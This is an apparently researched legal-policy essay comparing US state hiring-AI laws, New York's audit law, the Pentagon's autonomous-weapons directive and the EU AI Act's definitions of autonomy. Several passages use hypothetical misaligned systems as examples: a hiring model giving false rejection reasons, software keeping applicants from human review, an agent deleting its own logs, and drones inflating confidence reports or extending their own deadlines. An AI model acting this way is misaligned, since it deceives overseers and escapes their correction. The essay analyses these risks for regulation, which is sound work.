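Colorado's act clearly covers the software because it processes personal data, the decision concerns a job, and the ranking determines whose application anyone reads. The exclusion for tools that only organise applications for human review is a poor fit for one that ranks people by merit, though the vendor might invoke it. The company therefore has to write to each of the 180 applicants within 30 days and explain the ranking's role. If they all ask for human review, the company must read their applications or argue that doing so is not commercially reasonable. The act does not define "commercially reasonable", so much depends on the Attorney General's rules.

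The 19 people whose applications the recruiter read and rejected are a harder case. The ranking helped them, since otherwise she might never have opened their files. But if she read the files in ranked order, the application in nineteenth place may have had a worse chance than it would have had in second place.

In California, those 19 are probably outside the rules, because the recruiter analysed their applications and had the authority to choose any of them. The 180 are probably covered, because she looked at their rank at most. The rules apply to denying a job opportunity as well as to providing one, and the software alone determined 180 denials. The company could still object that it made only one decision, to hire one person out of 200, and that a human made it, but this objection is weak because it ignores those denials. The 180 applicants have a right to a notice and, on request, an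 explanation. They may have no right to opt out, because of the exception for hiring.

Suppose the recruiter opens all 200 files in ranked order. She spends five minutes on each of the top 20 and 30 seconds on each of the rest, which takes a little over three hours. California's regulations set no minimum review time, so the company has a decent argument that she was involved in every decision and that it uses no ADMT. In Colorado, the company has the same duties however long she spends on the files, as long as the ranking still affects whom she picks.

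### New York City's experience

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers to have their hiring software independently audited each year for race and sex bias, publish the results, and tell applicants that they use the software. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decision-making, which sounds about as broad as Colorado's test.

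The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then narrowed the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department's rules cover an employer only if it relies exclusively on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that weighs the software's score and an interview equally is not covered, even though the score may well determine who gets the job.

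*Null Compliance* (2024) studied the law's early months. Its 155 student investigators searched for the required documents as job seekers would. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted audit reports and 13 that had posted notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used such software, or may have hidden the audit on an obscure page. Others may have decided that their software did not count. The study uses the term "null compliance" for when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law or is exempt. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives the output. Job seekers have no formal way to challenge an employer's own assessment.

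Employers also had reasons to assess themselves generously. The maximum fine is $547,500 a year, according to the study, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. In nearly all the posted audits, the group with the lowest selection rate was selected more than four-fifths as often as the group with the highest, which meets the usual rule of thumb in US employment law. The software may have been that fair, but it is at least as likely that employers with worse results found a reason not to publish them.

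The journalist Hilke Schellmann said in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that many employers were exploiting a loophole by claiming that a human was involved. More than a year after the law took effect, the city said it had received no complaints.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, covering July 2023 to June 2025, helped to explain the silence. DLA Piper report that when the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

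The 17 problems concern employers that had already published audits, so they are evidence of weak enforcement rather than of a narrow definition. Either could explain the low number of published audits. Nobody can separate the two causes with the available data, since that would require knowing which employers used the software and how much weight they gave it.

Colorado avoids some of these difficulties because few companies could honestly call a ranking a trivial factor, even though many can say it was not the most important one. Colorado also imposes duties on developers, while New York's law applies only to employers and employment agencies. A vendor that sells ranking software for hiring will have to give its customers documentation for covered ADMT, so they can hardly claim to be unaware of the act. But a Colorado company still decides for itself whether the act covers it, and a rejected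 applicant who gets no notice still can't tell whether she should have had one. The act lets the Attorney General issue presumptions, so he could reduce this discretion with a rule that presumes material influence whenever software determines which applications a human reads.

### Nominal reviewers and ordinary software

Influence tests are most useful when a human formally decides but a system largely determines the outcome. This arrangement is common. *Null Compliance* found no vendor whose hiring tool appeared to replace human discretion completely, so a test that covered only complete replacement might have applied to no hiring tool in New York. Human review is also easy to fake. Under a test like California's, a company can escape its duties by adding a reviewer who looks competent on paper, unless a regulator shows that she didn't really analyse the files. Adding her doesn't help the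 company under Colorado's test, because its duties depend on the output's effect on the decision.

Colorado's test also covers a case that Article 22 probably misses, in which a system misleads a diligent reviewer. If hiring software reports a nonexistent gap in an applicant's employment and the recruiter believes it, the recruiter's involvement is still meaningful by most standards. But the software influenced the decision, so the act gives the applicant a right to an explanation and, within limits, another review.

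Businesses object that nearly all software influences decisions to some extent. For example, an online form that rejects applicants for a delivery job if they tick "no" next to "Do you have a driving licence?" is probably covered ADMT in Colorado, because it processes personal data, classifies applicants and determines the outcome. Yet every rejected applicant can guess the reason, so the act is over-inclusive here if its purpose is to protect people from decisions they can't understand. CalChamber's complaint that a privacy law was becoming a law about software in general has some merit in cases like this.

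However, covering the form places only a small burden on the employer, who has to post a notice and tell rejected applicants that they need a licence. A broad scope is easier to defend when the duties are light, and Colorado lightened them considerably when it dropped impact assessments. California chose a narrower scope and heavier duties, including an opt-out and a risk assessment.

The exclusions are a more serious weakness than the breadth. Suppose a language model writes a half-page summary of each application, with no score or recommendation, and the recruiter reads only the summaries. The employer can argue that the model only summarises information for human review, which the act exempts. But leaving an applicant's best job out of the summary can hurt the applicant as much as a low ranking, and the recruiter has less reason to question a summary because it looks like plain information.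 The employer would lose the exemption if the summary contained an inference that materially influenced the outcome, but proving this would require someone to compare the summary with the original application. California handles this case better, because a recruiter who reads only summaries has arguably not reviewed the other relevant information, so her involvement may not count.

A company may also find it difficult to measure a score's influence, because recruiters who say they barely look at it could be wrong about their own habits. To test this, the company could have some recruiters assess 50 applications without scores and compare their choices with those of colleagues who see the scores for the same applications. If these two groups disagree much more than two groups that both work without scores, the scores are affecting outcomes. Few companies will run such a test voluntarily, and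 neither state requires it.

### Goal-directedness, deception and oversight evasion under the state rules

Colorado and California both leave out goal-directedness, the least direct step on the four-step scale. Colorado's act mentions machine learning and large language models only to limit the exemption for spreadsheets, and that limit depends on how the software works rather than whether it pursues a goal.

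Both states are on the third step for deception, where a duty might reveal it. Colorado's human review could reveal deception only after the decision, and only if the applicant asked for the review. California's condition that the reviewer analyse other relevant information applies before the decision, but companies have to meet it only if they want to avoid the rules, so a company may prefer to send out notices instead. New York's bias audits would reveal little because they compare selection rates between groups and do not check whether the software's output is true.

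Colorado's duty on developers may prove more useful than any of these reviews. A developer must disclose the known limitations and risks of its system to the companies that use it. If its own tests show that a hiring model gives false reasons for its rankings, that is plausibly a known limitation it must disclose. The duty doesn't require developers to test for such behaviour, so a developer that never does has no such limitation to disclose.

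Neither definition mentions oversight evasion, but it can affect whether California's rules apply. If a recruitment system keeps borderline applicants from human review by scoring them as clear rejections, California's rules cover those decisions, as Article 22 would. Colorado's act covers them whether or not a human sees the file, because the score still influences the outcome. Applicants would learn from the act's notices that software played a part, but not that it had kept their applications from a human reviewer, unless the employer had found out.

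## The Pentagon test of whether a weapon selects and engages targets alone

The US military has had its own definition of machine autonomy since 2012. Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the targets. It does not consider how much software influenced that person, which is what determines whether Colorado's act covers a hiring tool. The directive is an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite by early September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December, so this section examines the January 2023 text.

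Countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the EU AI Act excludes military systems. The Pentagon's wording has therefore become a common reference point in public debate.

### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ...". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The 2012 version, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, said "human operator". Dropping "human" changed little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

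Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. One example is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches the screen. The gun still counts as autonomous because it fires without waiting for the sailor's approval.

A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else by itself, including finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and steering towards the target. The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class or type of target. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a commander sends it to destroy six tanks that a scout has just seen on a certain road, but autonomous if she sends it to destroy any tank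 of a certain model that it finds in the valley.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do but semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so a drone that could choose its own targets but is not meant to seems to fit both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. The directive classifies such weapons by the modes in which the military intends to use them. If one of those modes is autonomous, the rules for autonomous weapons apply, even if another is semi-autonomous. Commanders may not switch a semi-autonomous weapon to autonomous use without specific approval.

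The test works for the military that owns the weapon, but outsiders often cannot tell which category a weapon belongs to. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone. Government forces reportedly used the drone against retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, so some analysts call it fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that. Experts also disagree about Russia's V2U drone. Just Security describes it as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded such autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U.

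### Simple weapons and sophisticated ones

A weapon can count as autonomous without advanced technology. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Such a weapon needs a receiver and a way of steering towards a signal, but no ability to learn or plan.

The drones that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 had much more advanced software than the Harpy. They could continue after losing radio contact, recognise and prioritise targets with computer vision, and detonate by themselves. But operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, so these drones are closer to the semi-autonomous category than the Harpy is.

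The same radar-seeking munition can fall into different categories on different missions. The directive's semi-autonomous category includes homing munitions that lock on after launch, provided that their users' tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. If scouts have located a single radar on an otherwise empty island and a crew fires the munition at it, the crew has selected the target. But the munition selects the target if the crew launches it to patrol a coast for two hours and attack any radar that comes on.

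### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military puts them into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon allows for enough human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

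An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Retraining a drone's vision model so that the drone can attack boats as well as tanks would probably require one. A routine software update probably wouldn't, though it can change a neural network's behavior in ways its developers did not expect.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

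- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or massed attacks, and that target equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does

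The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because a crew facing twenty missiles has no time to approve every shot, and a mistake is less likely to kill someone if the weapon may only target equipment. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters more for AI because it covers any weapon whose operator formally picks the target, however much software contributed to the choice. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

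The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. The Institute for Law & AI counts a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI sections of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon would not discuss them when DefenseScoop (2023) asked that October.

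### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, or systems that are not weapon systems. It also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Once laid, a mine goes off without any further decision by a person, so the drafters needed to exclude it explicitly or a literal reader might have classified it as an autonomous weapon.

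The exclusion of cyberspace matters most for alignment. If the military deployed an AI agent that broke into enemy networks and decided by itself which power station to disable, the directive would not apply, even if the attack killed people in a nearby hospital. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive at that time. That judgment may well have been right in January 2023, when AI agents could do very little hacking on their own.

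The omission of unarmed platforms is less worrying because a surveillance drone cannot kill anyone itself, though it can send false information to people who can. So can software that recommends targets, which the directive does not cover unless it is itself a weapon system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, autonomous or not, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, US diplomats at the United Nations said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

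Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed Defense Department official says that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". A person is usually said to be in the loop if the weapon cannot attack without their approval, and on the loop if they only supervise it and can intervene. The directive requires neither for every weapon, and its senior review is a procedure for approving weapons that attack without a person approving the target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite a requirement that doesn't exist.

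Human judgment can also come much earlier under the Pentagon's standard than under the rules on decisions about people. Under California's regulations, human involvement means that someone analyses the output and other relevant information before deciding. A commander may satisfy the Pentagon's standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch a weapon, without seeing the particular target it attacks. She is more like a bank manager who approves a scoring formula and then lets it run than a loan officer who reviews each application.

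### Staying within the operator's intentions

The Department of Defense's directive comes close to the idea of misalignment when it requires weapons to stay within their users' intentions. A weapon must complete its attack within time, geographic and other limits consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator.

Suppose an operator sends a drone to destroy a rocket launcher before 15:00 and within a square 10 kilometres on each side. At 14:50 the launcher drives out of the square. The drone has to break off the attack or ask for instructions, even if it could easily catch up. If its developers had trained it only to destroy as many launchers as possible, it might pursue the launcher.

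The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term includes harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive lists coding errors, jamming and decoys among the possible causes of failure, but the list is open-ended, so it would also include a goal that a weapon had mistakenly acquired in training. Investigators would not have to prove that the weapon had such a goal, because the definition applies regardless of what caused the attack.

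The Pentagon also has to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Testers must look for unexpected emergent behaviour. Before a weapon enters use, they must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct later problems. Operators must get clear information about the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions off.

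These are good requirements, but some of them are hard to meet in combat. The drone can only turn back at the edge of its square if it can determine its position, and an enemy may prevent that by jamming satellite navigation. An operator who loses the radio link cannot deactivate the drone. One of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons is that they keep working without a link, so operators may be unable to switch them off in the situations where they are most useful.

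Operators can also form their intentions on bad information. Early in the war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Presumably the people who approved the strike meant to hit that building but not a school. The definition does not make clear whether this was an unintended engagement. If it was not, a system that mislabels a building can cause a terrible error even though the weapon does what its operator intended.

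Applying the requirements also takes staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By then the department had recorded 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

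### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gives the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September.

The Pentagon has been more open about its organisational plans. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons should begin operating by October 2027. Part of the new AI policy may never be made public, because the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

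The memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results, and correct it when necessary. The agent that deletes its log entries is not controllable, because its developers cannot see what it has done. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This resembles the technical half of alignment.

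These definitions are closer to alignment researchers' concerns than anything in the directive, and they also apply to software that is not a weapon. But they only set goals, and someone still has to work out how to test whether a system's internal behaviour serves the given objectives or just produces the right results during the test. The memorandum gives officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for AI but does not specify how they should measure steerability.

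The memorandum also directs agencies to speed up adoption by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hasty update. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops and on civilians in allied countries. An adversary might provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, hoping the host country would close its bases to US forces. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support software recommends the targets. He also told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

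His concern about manipulation is a strong argument for thorough testing, since a weapon that works well on a test range may fail against an enemy who has studied it. Supporters of moving quickly can answer that delay also leads to deaths if an opponent fields better weapons first. Horowitz worries less about the update than Gallego does, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

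### Scattered tanks and targeting software

Just Security recommends keeping the directive's basic structure and clarifying what counts as a specific target group. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and whether the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the drones hit the wrong vehicles.

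The article also raises the possibility that "any armored vehicle" might count as a group, but the directive already excludes general classes of target. The scattered formation is the harder problem. One sensible solution would be to treat the operator's selection as valid as long as someone or something keeps track of those particular tanks. Once the drones lose them and start looking for similar ones, the drones are selecting the targets.

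A CSIS paper proposes a larger change. It argues that the decision to kill increasingly happens in the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, while the drone only carries it out. Drones now fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and a single mission can occupy three to six people, so armies have a strong incentive to automate the coordination. The proposed definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

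This follows the directive's logic well, because if selecting a target means identifying it for attack, it should not matter which computer identifies it. But the new wording would still not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve, which is how such software is normally supposed to work today. The CSIS paper also describes its proposal as covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That description is far broader than the proposed definition and might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

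U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, explicitly covers recommendations. Its design rules apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". The bill also changes the definition of an autonomous weapon to one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets alone. Many guided missiles can identify a target by themselves, which could be enough to meet this definition because of the "or". The bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also includes that ability, so the same missile could fall into both categories.

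Civilian law has dealt with a similar problem. By the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, producing a target list that officers almost always approve would count as selecting the targets. Colorado's test would probably give the same result, since the list affects the outcome. But the usual objection to influence tests also applies. Commanders have always relied on maps and intelligence reports, so a rule covering everything that influences an attack would cover most of what a military headquarters does.

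### The Anthropic dispute

In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over issues including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Just Security cites the dispute as a sign that such questions will increasingly become public, and argues that companies and citizens need to know what the terms mean before taking a position.

The directive has no category for "fully autonomous" weapons, so a contract that prohibits using a model in them could be read in different ways. The company may think the ban covers the ship's gun that fires by itself, since the Pentagon classifies the gun as autonomous. The Pentagon may reply that the gun is not *fully* autonomous because a sailor supervises it. The contract would have to specify who must approve what, and when, to settle the matter.

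Such a clause could also fail to cover the most important uses. NOTUS reported that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. If officers approved each target, none of those attacks involved an autonomous weapon as the directive defines it. A company could therefore fully enforce its ban even while its model did most of the target selection.

The dispute is also about who decides how the military uses AI. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The June memorandum goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly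 act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers.

The military has a good reason for this, because a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle would have power over the troops using it. But the rule also makes safety problems harder to fix. If a developer discovers that its model misleads operators in certain situations, it has to persuade the government before it can correct the military's copies, so the people who know the model best may be unable to stop it. The Pentagon can also change the directive whenever it likes, which makes it an unreliable substitute for a company's own limits.

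### The case for a test based on the operator's role

A bank can correct a credit score and reconsider a loan, but a military inquiry cannot undo a deadly strike, so control over the strike has to come beforehand. Requiring a person to select each target also limits the damage from a faulty weapon. If a drone's vision model mistakes tractors for tanks, the operator may notice the error at the first tractor, while an autonomous drone can repeat it across a whole valley.

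When a named officer has selected the target, investigators also know whom to question. They can ask what she knew, what she intended and whether the attack was lawful. If she only launched the drone and it selected the tractor, she can fairly reply that she never decided to attack the tractor, and the people who designed and approved the drone can say the same.

The test also meets Schuett's criterion of practicability fairly well. Before formal development starts, reviewers can learn from the design and operating plans whether a person or the weapon will select the targets. Like Article 22, the test does not depend on the technology used, so it still applies as technology changes. A rule about AI would have missed the Harpy, which can attack the wrong radar just as a drone with a neural network can.

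These arguments are persuasive for weapons that choose their own targets, but weaker for weapons whose operators depend on a computer to tell them what they are looking at. Under the directive, an officer who approves 80 suggested targets in an hour has selected all of them, but people tend to accept a computer's suggestions too readily, so there is good reason to doubt how much she decided. The directive requires training and an interface that allows informed decisions, but it does not set a minimum time for a decision or limit the number of targets.

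Some senators want to put the operator's role into law. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the draft does not describe what that judgment involves. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Horowitz supports writing the human role into legislation, though he does not expect the update to weaken the directive much.

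### The directive on the four-step scale

The test of who selects the target is on the second step because it uses the absence of an operator at the moment of selection as a proxy for the risk that people will lose control of a weapon. This proxy works better here than in Article 22, since a weapon that chooses its own targets can do irreversible damage before anyone notices a fault. It is still rough, because it does not distinguish a radar-seeker that always turns back at its limits from a drone that ignores its limits.

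The directive leaves out goal-directedness. It puts a weapon that steers towards a signal in the same category as one that plans a route, waits for a patrol to pass and then attacks, if neither needs an operator to select the target. The memorandum's definition of steerability does refer to the objectives a system pursues, so the updated directive may come closer to covering goal-directedness.

The directive is on the third step for deception, since it imposes duties that might reveal it. Suppose a drone has learned in training that operators cancel attacks when it reports low confidence, so it begins to report high confidence regardless. Testers who compare its reports with its actual hit rate would probably notice. The directive also requires transparent feedback on the system's status, which gives testers grounds to reject the drone. Once the drone is in use, an operator who has only its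 own reports is in much the same position as the recruiter who reads only a model's summaries.

The directive does not mention oversight evasion, but it requires that a weapon end an attack at its limits and that it can still be deactivated. A weapon that ignored a command to stop would clearly violate these requirements. Schiff's bill would come close to covering the first step. It requires limits on a weapon's targets, area and time that the system "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". A drone that extended its own 15:00 deadline to finish off the launcher would break that rule, even if it then hit the target its operator had chosen.

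## Autonomy in the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, autonomy is one of several conditions that software must meet to count as an "AI system". The Act requires so little autonomy that an email spam filter has enough, whereas the Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it picks its own targets. Meeting the Act's conditions usually has no consequences, because the heaviest duties apply only to systems whose makers intend them for certain listed uses.

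Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The system infers from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, explain the definition element by element. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice may eventually disagree with them.

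### A low threshold for autonomy

Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the guidelines, this excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system is independent enough even if someone has to enter all the data, provided that person does not specify the exact output. Software that suggests a diagnosis after a doctor types in a patient's symptoms therefore has the necessary autonomy, even if the doctor never follows its suggestions.

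In the EU AI Act's definition, autonomy concerns how a system produces an output and has little to do with who acts on it. If a loan officer carefully reviews every file, her bank's software can fall outside the GDPR's and California's rules on automated decision-making, but her review doesn't affect whether the software is an AI system under the EU Act.

The adaptiveness condition excludes even fewer systems. Adaptiveness means that a system keeps learning while in use, but under the definition a system only "may" do so, and a model that stays fixed after training still qualifies. The output condition is also easy to meet, because outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the environment they influence can be a file system. The agent that deletes its own log entries is therefore an AI system under the Act, although the GDPR's rule and Colorado's act do not cover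 it.

### Inference

The definition's inference requirement excludes most ordinary software. Recital 12 leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. A thermostat is therefore not an AI system under the Act, and neither is a spreadsheet that rejects every applicant below a certain income, even though the spreadsheet's decisions can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The European Commission recognises two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer. The first is machine learning, used for example in a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. The second is reasoning from knowledge that experts encoded, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. The Commission's guidelines exclude from the definition basic data processing, very simple predictions (such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's) and some software for mathematical optimisation.

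The guidelines are confusing about logistic regression, a statistical method behind many traditional credit scores. They give it as an example of a well-established method that does not go beyond basic data processing, and they treat long use as a sign that a system does only such processing. A bank might conclude that its 1990s scorecard is not an AI system, although the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The passage can also be read as covering only software that speeds up such calculations. That reading is more sensible, because the first would exclude many of the systems the high-risk list seems to have been written for.

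The guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches through possible moves and evaluates positions with fixed rules. This addresses Schuett's complaint that definitions of AI cover game-playing programs that don't need regulation. But such a program is more goal-directed than a spam filter, which the definition includes. It plans several moves ahead, and the easiest way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win.

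### Whether "implicit objectives" include learned goals

The European Commission describes explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, for instance as a reward for the system to maximise. It describes implicit objectives as goals that nobody stated but that one can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. These "may arise from the training data" or from the system's interaction with its environment.

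The recruitment system that learned to give "lack of experience" as a false reason for rejections has the explicit objective of picking people who stay in the job. It is less clear whether getting recruiters to accept its rejections also counts as an objective under the Act.

The guidelines' wording suggests that a goal counts as an objective under the Act's definition if it arose in training and an observer can deduce it from the system's behaviour. Alignment researchers also usually identify goals from behaviour. The drafting history supports this reading. The Commission's original proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, referred to "human-defined objectives", but the final text no longer requires a human to have defined them. Recital 12 adds that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose.

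On a narrower reading, an objective is the task a system performs. The guidelines say that developers design AI systems to operate according to objectives, and give the example of a company's virtual assistant whose objective is to answer questions about documents accurately. "Implicit" would then cover a language model whose developer trained it to predict text and never wrote down "answer questions" as a goal. The recruitment system's tendency to give false reasons would be a defect in how it performs its task. Legislators may also have dropped "human-defined" just to avoid arguments about whether machine learning qualifies.

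The wider reading fits the guidelines better, because a goal that arises from a system's interaction with its environment is hard to describe as one that somebody designed. But the choice of reading makes very little difference. The recruitment system has at least one objective on either reading, so it meets this part of the definition. No duty in the Act depends on whether an objective is implicit, and Article 3(1) doesn't require a developer to look for learned goals. The wider reading mainly prevents developers from claiming that a system falls outside the Act because nobody gave it the goal it pursued.

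### Intended purpose and Annex III

Most AI systems face no requirements under the Act. High-risk systems are subject to rules on matters such as testing, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

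Within these areas, only the listed uses are high-risk. In employment, they include selecting applicants and managing workers. In essential services, they include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that software for assessing a company's creditworthiness is not high-risk unless it is intended to evaluate the finances of individuals. Similarly, an accounting firm's software for detecting money laundering is not a law enforcement system if the firm uses it to meet its own legal obligations.

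The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It has to classify the system before putting it on the market.

Human involvement does not affect this classification, because it depends on what the system is for. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter approve each rejection, which is a clear advantage over Article 22 and California's regulations.

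The degree of autonomy does matter if the Commission wants to extend the list, because Article 7 requires it to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. But any new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could add another kind of employment software, but it could not add AI agents that maintain their developers' code unless it could fit them into an area such as critical infrastructure.

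### The exemption for systems without material influence

Colorado's act covers software because it materially influences a decision. The EU Act uses almost the same phrase to let software out. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". At least one of four conditions must apply:

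- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task before an assessment.

The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies, documents its reasoning and registers the system. It can never use the exemption for a system that profiles people, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling.

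The European Commission wants companies to read the conditions for exemption narrowly. Software can scan visa files, sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and still be exempt, but not if it hides documents or labels some as less useful. An exempt tool that checks a finished decision may flag contradictions but not propose a substantially different outcome. Exempt preparatory software may show an official the legal provisions on housing benefit but not recommend refusing a particular claim.

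Software that ranks 200 job applicants by merit is profiling them, so its supplier cannot use the exemption. The half-page summaries that may fall outside Colorado's act would probably still be covered by the EU's. A model that condenses someone's application analyses a particular case, and if the summary omits her best job, relevant information is hidden, much as it might be with the visa software. The supplier could argue that the model only reorganises text, as a translation program does, but this argument is weaker in the EU than in Colorado because the EU exempts a system only if it does not affect the substance of the decision.

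Under the draft guidelines, a supplier also cannot gain an exemption by splitting its product into harmless parts. Suppose one AI agent reads CVs, another extracts employment dates, a third looks up former employers and a fourth writes a shortlist. The agent that extracts dates might be exempt by itself, but the guidelines treat the four as one system because together they influence whom the employer interviews.

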